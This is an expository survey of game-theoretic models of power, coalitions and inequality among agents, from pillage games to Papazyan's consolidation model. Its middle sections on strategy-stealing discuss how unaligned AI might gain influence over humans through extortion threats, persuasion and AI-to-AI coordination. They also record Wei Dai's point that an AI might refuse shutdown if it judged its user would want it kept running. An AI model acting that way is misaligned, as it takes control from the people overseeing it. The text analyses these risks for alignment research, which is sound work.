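So far, a group has been as strong as the sum of its members. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, compare several other rules, some of which Jordan had proposed. With three agents, the rule determines which distributions are stable:

| What makes a group powerful | Stable distributions, in any order |
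| --- | --- |
| The sum of its members' wealth | 1, 0, 0; 1/2, 1/2, 0; 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| The sum of the square roots of their wealth | 1, 0, 0; 1/2, 1/2, 0; 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Its number of members, with wealth breaking ties | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| The wealth of its richest member | 1, 0, 0; 1/2, 1/2, 0; 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Under the square-root rule, an agent with four times as much wealth is only twice as strong. If two rivals split the remaining wealth equally, the richest agent therefore needs more than two-thirds of all wealth to be stronger than both combined.

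If a coalition is only as strong as its richest member, equality is stable for any number of agents. Nine agents with 10 units each can't rob a tenth with the same amount, because together they are no stronger than it is. In the other games, equality among ten agents is unstable because they can pool their strength. Jordan proved that no stable set exists for some rules under which strength depends on both the number of members and their wealth.

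The absolute amount of wealth can matter too. Suppose a group's power equals its total wealth plus 2 units for each member. If one of three agents owns all the wealth and the total is 1 unit, that agent has a power of 3 and the other two have a combined power of 4, so they can rob it. If the total is 1,000 units, the owner has a power of 1,002 and the other two still have 4. The owner's share is the same in both cases, but growth has made it safe because the power each member adds stayed fixed.

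Poor coordination among attackers can also save the strongest agent. In Acemoglu and colleagues' example, the three attackers have a combined strength of 12 units against the strongest agent's 10, so they can eliminate it if they lose nothing by fighting together. If fighting together reduces their strength by more than a sixth, they have less than 10 units and the strongest agent can eliminate all of them.

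Distance can also make it harder for agents to combine. In Jung's model, they can combine strength only after gathering in the same region. With three agents, this adds stable distributions in which one agent has more than half of the wealth and the other two, in different regions, split the rest equally. Jung considers some of these implausible, because the richest agent could rob its rivals one at a time. With four agents and two regions, no stable set exists. But if agents can foresee how a series of robberies will end, the stable distributions of wealth are the same as without regions.

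### If agents don't know who is stronger

Agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 keep the peace because each knows who would win the next fight. Suppose the agents with 3 and 4 each wrongly believe they are stronger than the other. Both are then willing to eliminate the agent with 5, since each expects to win the fight that follows. Misjudging the target can be just as dangerous. If three agents attack a rival they think has power 10, but it really has 13, the rival eliminates all three.

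Rowat and Kerber suggest that robbery without cost makes most sense when everyone knows how powerful everyone else is. Their examples include merchant ships that surrender to pirates and junior staff who put up with abuse from their superiors, since both would lose a fight. Rubinstein comments at the end of *Equilibrium in the Jungle* that societies often create rituals that help people recognise relative power and so avoid the costs of conflict.

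If the stronger side can still lose, agents may gain nothing by combining against the strongest, even when they know everyone's strength. Suppose the three agents with 12 units between them attack the agent with 10, and their chance of success is 12/22, as in the ratio form with m = 1. The agent with power 3 would have a 12/22 chance of getting 3/12 of the prize, which is worth 3/22 on average. It would get the same share if all four stayed at peace and divided the prize in proportion to power. This is also true of its two partners, so the three gain nothing on average by attacking, and any damage from the fight would leave them worse off.

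With m = 4, their chance of success rises to 0.675, and they gain from attacking if the attack destroys less than about 19 percent of the prize. The strongest agent is therefore in most danger when a small advantage is decisive and fighting destroys little of the prize. The same conditions made B's larger gain dangerous to A in Powell's model.

### If promises bind

Binding commitments would remove the fear of betrayal, protecting some agents and endangering others. Among agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two could sign a pact not to attack each other and then eliminate the third. If partners must divide the prize in proportion to their power, the agents with 3 and 4 prefer each other, because a weaker partner takes a smaller share. They get 43 and 57 percent of the prize, and the agent with 5 gets nothing.

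If they can also bargain over the shares, the agent with 5 can make the agent with 4 a better offer, perhaps an equal partnership and 60 percent of the prize. The agent with 3 can then offer 65 percent, and so on. The prize is fixed, so whatever division a pair proposes, the excluded agent can offer one of them more. The bidding ends only when two agents sign an agreement. Their different strengths no longer give any of them an advantage, because any two can defeat the third, as with the agents that had 49, 49 and 2 units.

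The agent with power 10 is certain to lose when nobody can trust it, but binding promises let it avoid this. It can offer half of the prize to the agent with power 5 and commit not to attack it later. That is more than the 42 percent the weaker agent would get by joining the other two. The other two can make counteroffers, but the strongest agent now needs only one partner out of three, while its rivals can defeat it only if all three stay together. Each of them therefore has a reason to ally with it.

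All the agents could also sign one treaty that protects everyone. If their powers were 3, 4 and 5 and the treaty divided the prize in proportion, the weakest agent would get 25 percent. If it expected each pair to be equally likely to form and to split the prize equally, it would get a third on average by refusing, so it might demand better terms. The agent with 5 would get 42 percent from the treaty and has the most reason to sign. Timing also affects the treaty's chances, because two agents that have already committed to each other don't need the third.

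## Whether a majority of agents can keep its share of the future (2017 to 2021)

In most coalition models, a majority can take what the rest hold. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have asked whether the majority can at least keep the share it starts with if most of the world's powerful agents share human goals and a few don't.

Jessica Taylor gave a partial answer in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* (2017). Her games divide a total of 1 among the players, with no negative shares, so one player's gain is a loss for others. The games are also symmetric, meaning all players have the same options and their shares depend on what everyone does, not on who does it. The shares may also depend on something nobody knows in advance, such as which of two technologies will work.

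### What a majority can gain and what it can guarantee

Taylor's first theorem describes the best case for a majority. Suppose ten agents each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number split everything equally. Six allies secretly agree on a random number and all name it. Their number is always the most popular, and an outsider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing it. The other four do best by naming four different numbers, but still get less than 0.06 percent of the total on average. With more numbers to choose from, they would get even less. A minority therefore can't count on a significant share in every such game, even if it includes 40 percent of the players.

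The six win because only they know which number they will all name. If the other four find out the number, all ten agents name it and the four get 40 percent. The six must also be able to communicate. In *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker*, Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) distinguish coalitions with full communication from those with only partial communication. In the number game, allies who can't share a random choice must either pick separately and rarely match, or settle on a predictable number that the others can name too.

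The second theorem describes what a majority can guarantee. Suppose nine of the ten agents are allies and the tenth plays alone. The nine find out the tenth agent's strategy, meaning how likely it is to choose each action, and each of them independently follows it. By symmetry, each of the ten can then expect 10 percent, so the nine can expect 90 percent between them. They don't need to know which technology will work, because each of them is as likely to make any given bet as the tenth agent is.

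If the minority has several members, the majority divides itself into groups of the minority's size, and each group copies the minority's joint strategy. The theorem guarantees nothing for any agents left over. If the minority makes up a fraction s of the agents, and k is the largest whole number no greater than 1/s, the majority can expect at least (k − 1) / k of the total.

| Agents in the majority | Agents in the minority | k | Majority's guaranteed share |
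| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 80% |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 66.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 50% |

This guarantee doesn't require the majority to keep secrets better than the minority, which matters because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Each copying group is no larger than the minority and only has to coordinate among its own members.

Copying is harder when agents start in different positions. An agent that controls the only deep-water port can charge tolls, but an inland agent would gain nothing by building docks. It would instead have to copy how the first agent turned its position into an advantage. Taylor considered this a major problem and left open how to define that kind of copying.

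### A majority that can only lose

The table guarantees six agents out of ten only half of the total. A game with five players shows that a majority can't always keep its full share, however cleverly it plays, so even a better proof could not guarantee that for every majority.

Each of five players picks red or blue. Each player in the larger group then pays one dollar to each player in the smaller group, and nobody pays if all five pick the same colour. Suppose two players form an alliance and pick different colours.

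| The other three pick | Sizes of the groups | The two allies' payoff | The other three's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the same colour | 4 and 1 | −1 + 4 = 3 | −3 |
| Two of one colour, one of the other | 3 and 2 | −2 + 3 = 1 | −2 − 2 + 3 = −1 |

The two allies come out ahead in both cases, even if the other three see their choices before picking.

We can turn the dollar payoffs into shares by giving each player 0.2 plus a tenth of its payoff. No player can lose more than $2, so no share falls below 0, and the five shares always add up to 1. The two allies together get 0.5 or 0.7, so the other three get at most half of the total, although they are 60 percent of the players. Taylor's theorem guarantees half to a majority of this size, and this example shows that no better guarantee is possible.

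The three lose because one of them is left without a partner. Two of them can copy the allies by picking different colours, and the two pairs then do equally well. The remaining player always lands in the larger group and loses $2, which leaves each pair $1 ahead. Having an even number of members matters more to an alliance in this game than its size. Among seven players, four allies who pick two of each colour always beat the other three.

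A larger version of the game has 299 players and 100 colours, and the players with the least popular colours split a dollar from everyone else. If 100 allies each pick a different colour, the other 199 players, a majority of almost two-thirds, get at most half of the total. Once a majority reaches two-thirds, the share it can guarantee itself jumps to two-thirds. The shortfall is much smaller for very large majorities. One with 98.5 percent of the players can guarantee itself 98.48 percent of the total.

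Taylor's theorem also treats the majority as a single decision-maker. In the five-player game, the three can get half of the total, but two of them get all of that half. The third gets nothing unless the others share, and so would rather be in one of the pairs. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), a team at DeepMind, describe forming an alliance in symmetric games of this kind as a social dilemma, in which each agent's interests can conflict with the group's. A coalition that promises its members 60 percent in total may not stay together if some of them expect nothing.

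### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied Taylor's argument to a world where humans control 99 percent of resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people didn't intend, controls the other 1 percent. If the humans divide into 99 groups that each gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry humans should end up with 99 percent of the influence over the future.

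This requires what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a comparable strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, while an AI that wants only paperclips can start making them at once.

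The name "strategy-stealing" comes from an argument about two-player games. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy, so the second player can't have one. In Christiano's version, humans only need their own AI systems to be as good as the AI at finding strategies, so they don't have to watch the AI and imitate it.

Christiano thought the assumption was most plausible for gathering resources. If an unaligned AI makes money, an aligned AI can make money in the same way and put it into a different bank account. A minority can't always copy a majority, because working with others who share one's values is more effective when those values are common. Some strategies may be impossible for anyone else to copy, such as exploiting obscure rules in a parliament that happen to favour one agent's values.

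He also argued that the agents are competing mainly over a fixed total. Facts about distant stars largely determine what a civilisation can eventually achieve. Human decisions change the date of space colonisation by decades, which matters little when astronomical events take billions of years. Decisions today would therefore mostly affect how much each agent's preferences count, unless they caused extinction.

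Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Many of them act like a multiplier on the minority's resources. If the minority starts with share s and its resources are g times as effective as everyone else's, its final share is gs / (gs + 1 − s), the same formula as for unequal growth.

| Minority's advantage (g) | Final share if it starts with 1% | Final share if it starts with 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
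| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 52.6% |
| 100 | 50.3% | 91.7% |

A tenfold advantage for an unaligned minority does little harm to a majority that holds 99 percent of resources. But among ten otherwise equal agents, the same advantage lets one unaligned agent outweigh the other nine combined.

### Goals that are easier to hand over

Christiano considered the most important failure to be that people may learn to build smart AI without learning to align it. If every smart AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would greatly help people who wanted paperclips and no one else.

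Institutions raise a similar problem. If large organisations work best when they pursue goals that are easy to measure, those goals gain an advantage over goals that are hard to measure. Christiano worried less about this because institutions have little power of their own. A company of 10,000 people may be much smarter than any one person, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends to people, who then have their own reasons to support it.

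Values can also change from one generation to the next. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no reliable way to make his descendants share them. Christiano called this the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed historically. He was fairly relaxed about it, partly because people today owe their own values to earlier generations that let values change. He worried more about stranger changes, such as any that genetic engineering might cause.

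The alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed that humans would probably keep their 99 percent if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting one another. But in a comment on Christiano's post, he said he was unsure how the world would reach that position. He mostly worried about people deploying AI without solving alignment, in which case he expected unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources. Taylor's theorem would then imply that those systems could keep their share, since it applies to any majority, whatever its goals.

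### Humans as a weak point

An aligned AI needs humans to stay alive, both because they want to and because they may have to tell it what to do with its influence. An AI that wants paperclips doesn't need humans, so it can threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems they depend on, and an aligned AI can't make an equivalent threat. The asymmetry could also favor humans, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure of their own. As a last resort, people could go into cold storage until the danger had passed, though Christiano expected most of them to hate the idea and thought it almost certainly wouldn't be necessary.

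If an aligned AI does whatever a particular person wants, someone else can redirect it by changing that person's mind, without killing anyone. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but they would give up much more than they would by physically isolating themselves from dangerous things.

Some ideas may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano's example is a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, which could be easier to sell than subtler values. People who held it could then use persuasion as a strategy that their rivals couldn't copy. This doesn't require powerful AI, so it could become a problem sooner than the threats to human survival.

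### Threats and risks that a majority can't copy

Suppose agents with 1 percent of resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of all resources. The agents with the other 99 percent would rather keep half than lose everything, so they may give in. Splitting into 99 groups that each make the same threat wouldn't help them, because the hundred demands would add up to fifty times the resources that exist.

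Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case because the total payoff in her games is always 1. An agent that can reduce the total to zero has a kind of absolute power that shares don't measure. Christiano had no firm view on how serious the problem was but could imagine it being a big one.

Risky technology creates a milder version of the problem, in which the majority can do better by accepting a smaller share. Suppose a technology doubles the holdings of any agent that uses it, but each use has a 10 percent chance of destroying everything. One reckless agent out of ten uses it and raises its share from 10 to 18.2 percent. If the other nine hold back, they control 81.8 percent of a world that survives with probability 0.9, so they get 74 percent of the future on average. If they copy the reckless agent, they keep their 90 percent share, but the world survives ten separate risks only 35 percent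 of the time, so their average falls to 31 percent.

Christiano thought recklessness probably didn't matter much, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. The writer Wei Dai responded that some people want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and could build AI systems for that purpose. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage and said this might deserve its own entry on the list.

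Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a later comment that, even without threats, small groups can gain by leaving safety spending to others. Suppose the future is worth 100 units, and each unit spent on safety lowers the chance of losing it by 2 percentage points. Each unit spent is then worth 2 units to the world. A united majority with a 99 percent claim on the future gains 1.98 units from each unit it spends, so it has reason to spend, while an AI with a 1 percent claim gains only 0.02 units and doesn't. If the majority divided into 99 groups that copied the AI, none of them would spend on safety either, so the strategy that preserves the majority's share would leave everyone in more danger.

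### Coordination and spending on other things

Agents with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to work together. Several unaligned AIs could agree on a formula that combines their goals and then act as one, while humans who don't yet know what they want have to set up a government for whatever they produce together. The 1 percent could then be more efficient than any of the 99 human groups. The damage depends on the size of that advantage. If acting as one coalition doubles what its resources achieve, its final share is only 2 percent.

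Christiano thought humans had reasonable ways to close the gap. They could fairly divide what they produce and argue later about its use, or let everyone who contributed vote on certain uses. They could also hold a lottery in which each group's chance of winning matches its contribution and the winner controls everything. On average nobody loses influence, and afterwards only one group has to make decisions, but a group with diminishing returns to resources would dislike the gamble. Christiano noted that many of these arrangements work much better among people who trust one another.

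The majority may also want things other than influence over the distant future. If an AI with 1 percent of resources spends everything on long-term influence, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99 percent on it, the AI ends up with about 9 percent of the influence. Humans may also have scruples about how they acquire resources. Christiano described the spending gap as a one-time advantage that a majority might partly undo, for instance by taxing savers. A lasting gap in growth rates would be more serious because it would compound.

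He also listed the possibility that civilisations like ours exist inside simulations, and that part of what they do could be to influence the simulations' results. He found this strange but saw no obvious reason it would favour one side.

### Wei Dai's objections

Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to use as a starting point, with the possible failures treated as separate risks. He added that a large majority wouldn't have to rely on copying, because it could stop a minority from doing something harmful.

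Wei Dai doubted that people could use the assumption this way. He argued that it had become a research goal, which was to build AI that makes strategy-stealing possible and then rely on it. This plan is good only if strategy-stealing is achievable and flexible influence gets people most of what they really want. If either condition fails, it might be better to seek a decisive lead over unaligned AI, or to get governments to prevent anyone from building it. Christiano replied that he had meant strategy-stealing as an assumption within an argument and would welcome a separate name for the goal.

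Flexible influence also loses value if some decisions can't wait. Dai suggested that agents might have to make certain very important choices before doing much computing, so a race for resources would use up the time they had to make them. Finnveden thought most computing was harmless in this respect. For example, working out how to cool chips better shouldn't affect later bargaining with other civilisations.

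Alignment researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Dai's main objection was that there is a basic tension between respecting a user's short-term wishes in this way and competing with an AI that plans far ahead. He compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player can tell that the opponent is getting better positions, but can't do anything about it except hand every move to another AI that plays to win.

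Christiano answered that the user's instruction would be broader than "start a car company", and closer to "acquire influence that I can use later, and make sure I stay in control of it". If the user expected other agents' resources to be more useful, the AI would serve the user better by gathering the same kind. Even an AI that knew nothing about its user's values could look for strategies that help with many different long-term goals.

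This reply relies on what users would want after reflection, since they can't evaluate every strategy themselves. Dai pointed out that an AI guided by those wishes might refuse to shut down if it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that it might be wise to ensure that an AI can always be corrected, even when its user would on reflection want otherwise. The two didn't resolve how much less competitive this would make AIs, and the majority's share depends on that.

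Dai also suggested that an unaligned AI could choose a strategy because its rivals would find it repugnant, such as one that relies on large numbers of suffering subprograms. Humans could then match it only by doing something they considered terrible. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

### How far the theorems support the assumption

*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) is a forum post on the different ways researchers use the term "strategy-stealing". It argues that neither of Taylor's theorems gives much support to Christiano's more general claim, because the first covers a very particular game and the second requires a majority of a certain size that already knows the other side's strategy. The post considers it practically impossible to make the assumption true, since that would require solving many other problems.

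Christiano appealed to symmetry cautiously and said there was no clean argument for the assumption. But Taylor's proof does not cover the case raised in the objection. The proof takes the minority's strategy as given and lets the majority respond to it. If the minority can hide its strategy, or is the only side able to understand it, the majority cannot copy it. Christiano's answer was that aligned AI would find equally good strategies on its own, but this depends on the two sides being equally skilled and does not follow from the theorem.

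The post still treats the idea as useful for thinking about competition. Success sometimes depends on a single resource, such as money, and the best way to get more of it may be obvious to everyone, so nobody has to steal a strategy. Some researchers use the term in another sense, for an AI that is equally good at pursuing any goal people might give it. An AI can have or lack this property even when it has no rivals.

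Forum readers were mostly sceptical. Of the 23 who estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on, half gave 28 percent or less, and the answers ranged from 5 to 75 percent. They were volunteers, so these figures are better evidence of the range of opinion among people who knew the argument than of whether the assumption is right.

### When one agent's power is another's loss

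Taylor's and Christiano's arguments concern the shares that groups end up with. Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), asked how much each agent could achieve. They defined an agent's power as the highest expected reward it could get by changing its own actions while everyone else's strategies stay the same. If the agent might have any of several goals, its power is the average of this reward over those goals.

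Two beginners playing chess can both have a lot of power in this sense. Each could win by playing well against the other's poor moves, even though they can't both win.

Stavrianos and Turner proved that in a constant-sum game, the players' powers add up to at least the constant, and to exactly the constant only at a Nash equilibrium. A player's expected reward can't exceed its power, which is the most it could expect to get against the other players' strategies. Since the expected rewards add up to the constant, the powers must add up to at least that much. The two totals are equal only if every player is already doing the best it can against the others, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

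In matching pennies, two players, C and D, each show heads or tails. C gets 1 if the coins match, and D gets 1 if they don't. The other player gets 0, so the rewards always add up to 1.

| C plays | D plays | C's power | D's power | Total power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads or tails at random | Heads or tails at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always heads | Heads or tails at random | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
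| Always heads | Always tails | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first row is the Nash equilibrium, since neither player can do better than 0.5 against a random opponent. In the second row, C is predictable, so D could win every time by always showing tails. D doesn't, so each player still gets 0.5 on average, and the extra 0.5 in the total is the reward D misses.

Stavrianos and Turner suggested that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them, but not every improvement reduces total power. If D starts in the second row of the table and improves its play by always showing tails, total power rises from 1.5 to 2, because D is now predictable too and C could win by switching to tails. The theorem proves only that total power is lowest at equilibrium, not that agents reach equilibrium or that every step towards better play reduces the total.

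The researcher Adam Shimi said the result seemed obvious, since playing better at a constant-sum game leaves less for others. Turner replied that it hadn't been obvious to him, because he had at first expected total power to stay the same whatever the players did. He also valued having a definition that matched earlier work on single agents. Shimi became more interested after working through this point, but he noted that measuring anyone's power now requires knowing what everyone else will do.

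The definition also leaves out the power a player gains by committing to a move. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Turner acknowledged that this is a real kind of power but considered it outside the scope of the theorem, which takes the other players' strategies as fixed.

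### Capable agents whose interests partly agree

Most agents aren't in a constant-sum game, which limits how far the theorem applies to them. At a Nash equilibrium in any game, each agent's power equals the reward it gets, because it has no better option. But the total reward can differ from one equilibrium or game to another.

The earlier raiding game shows the difference. C and D each have 10 units and care about how many units they have. A lone raider takes 5 units from its victim, and raiding uses up a fixed number of the raider's own units.

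| Situation | Total units | Total power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A raid uses up 2 units and neither agent raids | 20 | 26 |
| A raid uses up 2 units and both agents raid (equilibrium) | 16 | 16 |
| A raid uses up 6 units and neither agent raids (equilibrium) | 20 | 20 |

In the first row, each agent could get 13 units by raiding alone, so their powers add up to 26 even though there are only 20 units. When both raid, their total power falls to 16. So far this resembles the constant-sum case. But if raids used up more units, the agents would be just as capable and their total power at equilibrium would be 20. An enforceable peace treaty would have the same effect, since neither agent could raid and each would keep 10 units. If C and D cared only about their shares, their powers would add up to 100 percent at equilibrium in either case, and neither change could raise that total.

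At the opposite extreme, all agents have the same goal. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that each would then have as much power as it possibly could, but a shared goal doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two agents both get 1 if their coins match and 0 if they don't. If both always show heads, each has a power of 1. If both choose at random, each has a power of only 0.5. This is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing its own choice alone.

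*Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), a follow-up to the theorem, treats identical and directly opposed goals as the two extremes of a more general relationship between how well agents' interests agree and how scarce power is. Stavrianos hoped that such a relationship would explain why an AI with goals unrelated to human ones would compete with people for power. The constant-sum theorem doesn't establish this, because unrelated goals aren't necessarily opposed. Two agents with unrelated goals may compete for the same computing power, or they may need different things and have little reason to interfere with each other.

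Turner later qualified the link to real AI systems as well. In a note on his website's copy of the post, he warned that the post treats reward as if it specified an agent's goal. In his view, rewards change an AI's behaviour during training, but the AI doesn't necessarily end up wanting reward. Two systems that had opposite rewards in training therefore wouldn't necessarily be in a constant-sum game after deployment.

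## Whether rough equality among many agents lasts (2023 to 2026)

Most of the models so far give agents a certain amount of power and then let them fight, trade or form coalitions. But agents can also spend resources on becoming more powerful, and some may grow faster than others. Either could make ten agents that start with 10 units each unequal.

### Why a stronger agent may gain more from extra power

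In the difference form, where success depends on the gaps between agents' efforts, a small lead can make further gains easier. If an agent's chance of winning is p, a little more power raises that chance in proportion to p × (1 − p). Suppose one of ten agents reaches a 20 percent chance, leaving the other nine with 8.9 percent each. Then p × (1 − p) is 0.16 for the leader and 0.08 for each of the others, so a small increase in power raises the leader's chance about twice as much as the same increase would raise another agent's.

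The leader has this advantage only if there is a third agent. With two agents, if one has a 70 percent chance of winning and the other 30 percent, multiplying each agent's chance of winning by its chance of losing gives 0.21 for both. In general, the leader's return minus a rival's is (p − q)(1 − p − q), where p is the leader's chance of winning and q is the rival's. The second factor is the chance that some other agent wins, which is zero when there are only two.

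### Two rivals

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2023) studies the two-agent case, in which an elite that controls the state competes with the rest of society. The elite builds up the state's capacity, which is productive but also helps it control society, and society can build up its own capacity to act together. The outcome depends on how strong each side is at the start. A strong society and a weak elite produce a weak state, a weak society and a strong elite produce a despotic one, and two evenly matched sides produce an "inclusive" state, in which both become powerful.

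In the model in Papazyan's *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (2025), two agents always get the same return from extra power, but their power diverges because their costs differ. An agent below a certain level of power faces an extra cost for every unit it adds, and that extra cost is larger the further below the level it is.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the decisiveness, k, is 0.04, so one more unit of power is worth 4 × p × (1 − p). Power decays, and an agent must spend 0.3 to replace each lost unit, plus 0.01 for every unit its power is below 50.

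| Power of the two agents | Value of one more unit to each | Cost to the first | Cost to the second | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 40 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Both build up power |
| 50 and 10 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.70 | The second lets its power decay |

In the first row, each agent has to keep building because the other does, and neither pulls ahead. Economists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The second row shows the discouragement effect, in which an agent that is far behind stops trying. Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "narrow corridor" for the range of starting points from which competition keeps the two sides in balance.

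### From two agents to any number

Papazyan extends the model to any number of agents. Each agent belongs to a lineage and inherits its predecessor's power, minus a fixed amount lost to decay. It decides how much power to add, competes for a prize, and passes its power on, without caring what its successors win. The two main assumptions are that adding power faster takes more resources per unit and that the difference form gives each agent's chance of winning. Existing power can reduce the resources needed to add more, as in the two-agent model, but it doesn't have to.

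An agent adds power until another unit isn't worth the investment. If even the first unit isn't worth it, the agent adds nothing and lets its power decay. Papazyan proves that this leads to a single path from any starting point, and that only three kinds of arrangement are stable, meaning that agents return to them after a small disturbance. These are equality, where all agents have maximum power or all have none; oligarchy, where a group has the maximum and the rest have none; and dictatorship, where only one agent has any power.

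Oligarchies combine the two effects. Suppose three agents have 50, 50 and 20 units, with the same prize and decisiveness as before, and any agent must spend 0.3 to replace a lost unit, however many it holds. The two leaders keep adding power in response to each other. The third agent also adds power at first, but more slowly, because a unit is worth 0.98 to each leader and only 0.46 to it. Once it trails them by about 43 units, a unit is worth less to it than the 0.3 needed to replace one, so it stops replacing its losses and drops out.

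Papazyan's main result is that equality among powerful agents always becomes unstable once there are enough of them. In this example, one more unit of power is worth 4 × (n − 1) / n² to each of n equal agents, which is 1 for two agents but only 0.36 for ten. With 13 agents it falls to 0.28, less than the 0.3 that replacing a unit costs, so they stop maintaining their power. Each of the 13 faces so many equally strong rivals that extra power hardly improves its chances, whereas the problem in the first illustration was the leader's advantage.

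To find the other stable outcomes we also need the cost of a unit for an agent that adds power very slowly, which we can set at 0.2. Papazyan's conditions then give the following results:

| Agents | Value of one more unit among equals | Does equality at maximum power last? | Does equality at zero power last? | Power of a stable dictator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | Yes | No | No dictator lasts |
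| 3 | 0.89 | Yes | No | 78 |
| 10 | 0.36 | Yes | No | 115 |
| 20 | 0.19 | No | Yes | 134 |
| 100 | 0.04 | No | Yes | 175 |

A dictatorship can last among three or more agents but not between two. With two, a unit of power is worth as much to the powerless agent as to the dictator, and the powerless agent can gain its first unit more easily. As the number of agents rises from three, the dictator still wins about 92 percent of the prize but needs more power to do it, because every powerless agent keeps a small chance of winning. Papazyan proves in general that stable dictators are more powerful in larger groups.

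Small oligarchies also survive any increase in the number of agents if the maximum level of power is high enough. In this example, an oligarchy can have up to 12 members, the same limit as for equality, because the powerless agents outside it put hardly any pressure on its members. Snidal found that larger numbers make relative gains matter less and uneven deals easier to accept, but in Papazyan's model they make it harder for the agents to stay equal.

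If decisiveness (k) doubles to 0.08, equality at maximum power unexpectedly holds for up to 25 agents instead of 12. An agent then loses more by falling slightly behind, so each has a stronger reason to keep up. Papazyan points out that this preserves equality only among agents that are already nearly equal. If one is well ahead, higher decisiveness gives it more reason to pull away.

### What Papazyan's result depends on

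Papazyan concludes that large societies inevitably become unequal unless someone intervenes, and that current trends towards oligarchy won't correct themselves. The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate its model from data, so its conclusions are only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

In one exception in the table, equality at zero power becomes easier to sustain as the number of agents grows, because the first unit of power is worth less to each of them. The agents can then stay unarmed without a treaty, but this equality is fragile. Among 20 unarmed agents, one that somehow got about 13 units ahead would find it worthwhile to keep going until it had 134.

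The result also depends on the size of the prize. The example keeps it at 100 however many agents compete, so a newcomer only adds to the competition. If each agent instead adds 10 to the prize, one more unit of power is worth 0.36 to each of ten equal agents and 0.396 to each of a hundred. Both exceed the 0.3 needed to replace it, so five or more agents can stay equal at maximum power. If each adds only 5, no number of agents can. According to an appendix to the paper, equality survives in large groups only if total resources grow fast enough with the number of agents. AI agents that bring their own computing power and produce things of value would be closer to the case of a growing prize than to a contest for a fixed one. Whether they stay equal would then depend on how much each one adds, which is an absolute quantity.

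The agents are also short-sighted. Among 20 agents under a dictator with 134 units of power, a powerless agent has a 0.4 percent chance of winning, and one more unit is worth less than 0.02 to it. Building up 134 units of its own would raise its chance to 48 percent. That would cost at least 27, at 0.2 or more per unit, for a prize of 100 that is offered repeatedly. No generation in the model tries this, because adding power quickly is too expensive and its successors would get most of the benefit. Papazyan acknowledges that equality at maximum power becomes the only stable outcome if agents are patient enough, but considers the reason uninformative. That case may be more relevant to AI agents that expect to keep running for decades.

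The agents in this model also cannot form coalitions. Papazyan suggests that coalitions might counteract the drift towards oligarchy, but leaves the question to later work. For example, nineteen agents under a dictator could pool resources to arm one challenger, if they trusted it not to become the next dictator.

### When one agent grows faster

Equality can also end without anyone competing for power, if one agent grows faster than the rest. Suppose an agent with 1 percent of all resources triples its holdings every year, while everyone else's double. Its holdings grow by a factor of 1.5 a year relative to everyone else's, so it overtakes the other 99 percent after about 11 years. By then, the others have about 2,600 times what they started with.

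| Years | Share of an agent that starts with 1% | Share of an agent that starts with 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 45.8% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 86.5% |
| 15 | 81.6% | 98.0% |
| 20 | 97.1% | 99.7% |

A temporary advantage upsets equality much less than a permanent one. If one of ten equal agents triples its holdings each year for three years while the others double theirs, and then slows to their pace, its share rises to 27 percent of the total and stays there. So whether rough equality lasts depends a lot on whether the others can copy whatever made that agent grow faster.

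The other nine can also act together. The fast-growing agent becomes stronger than any one of them almost immediately, but it takes about 5.4 years to become stronger than all nine combined. Until then, if strength adds up, they can stop it together. They can also foresee being overtaken, which gives them a reason to unite early. This is probably the best argument for expecting many agents to last. A leader has to turn a small lead into dominance before its rivals catch up or combine, and most ways of doing that, such as buying up an industry or winning political power, take years.

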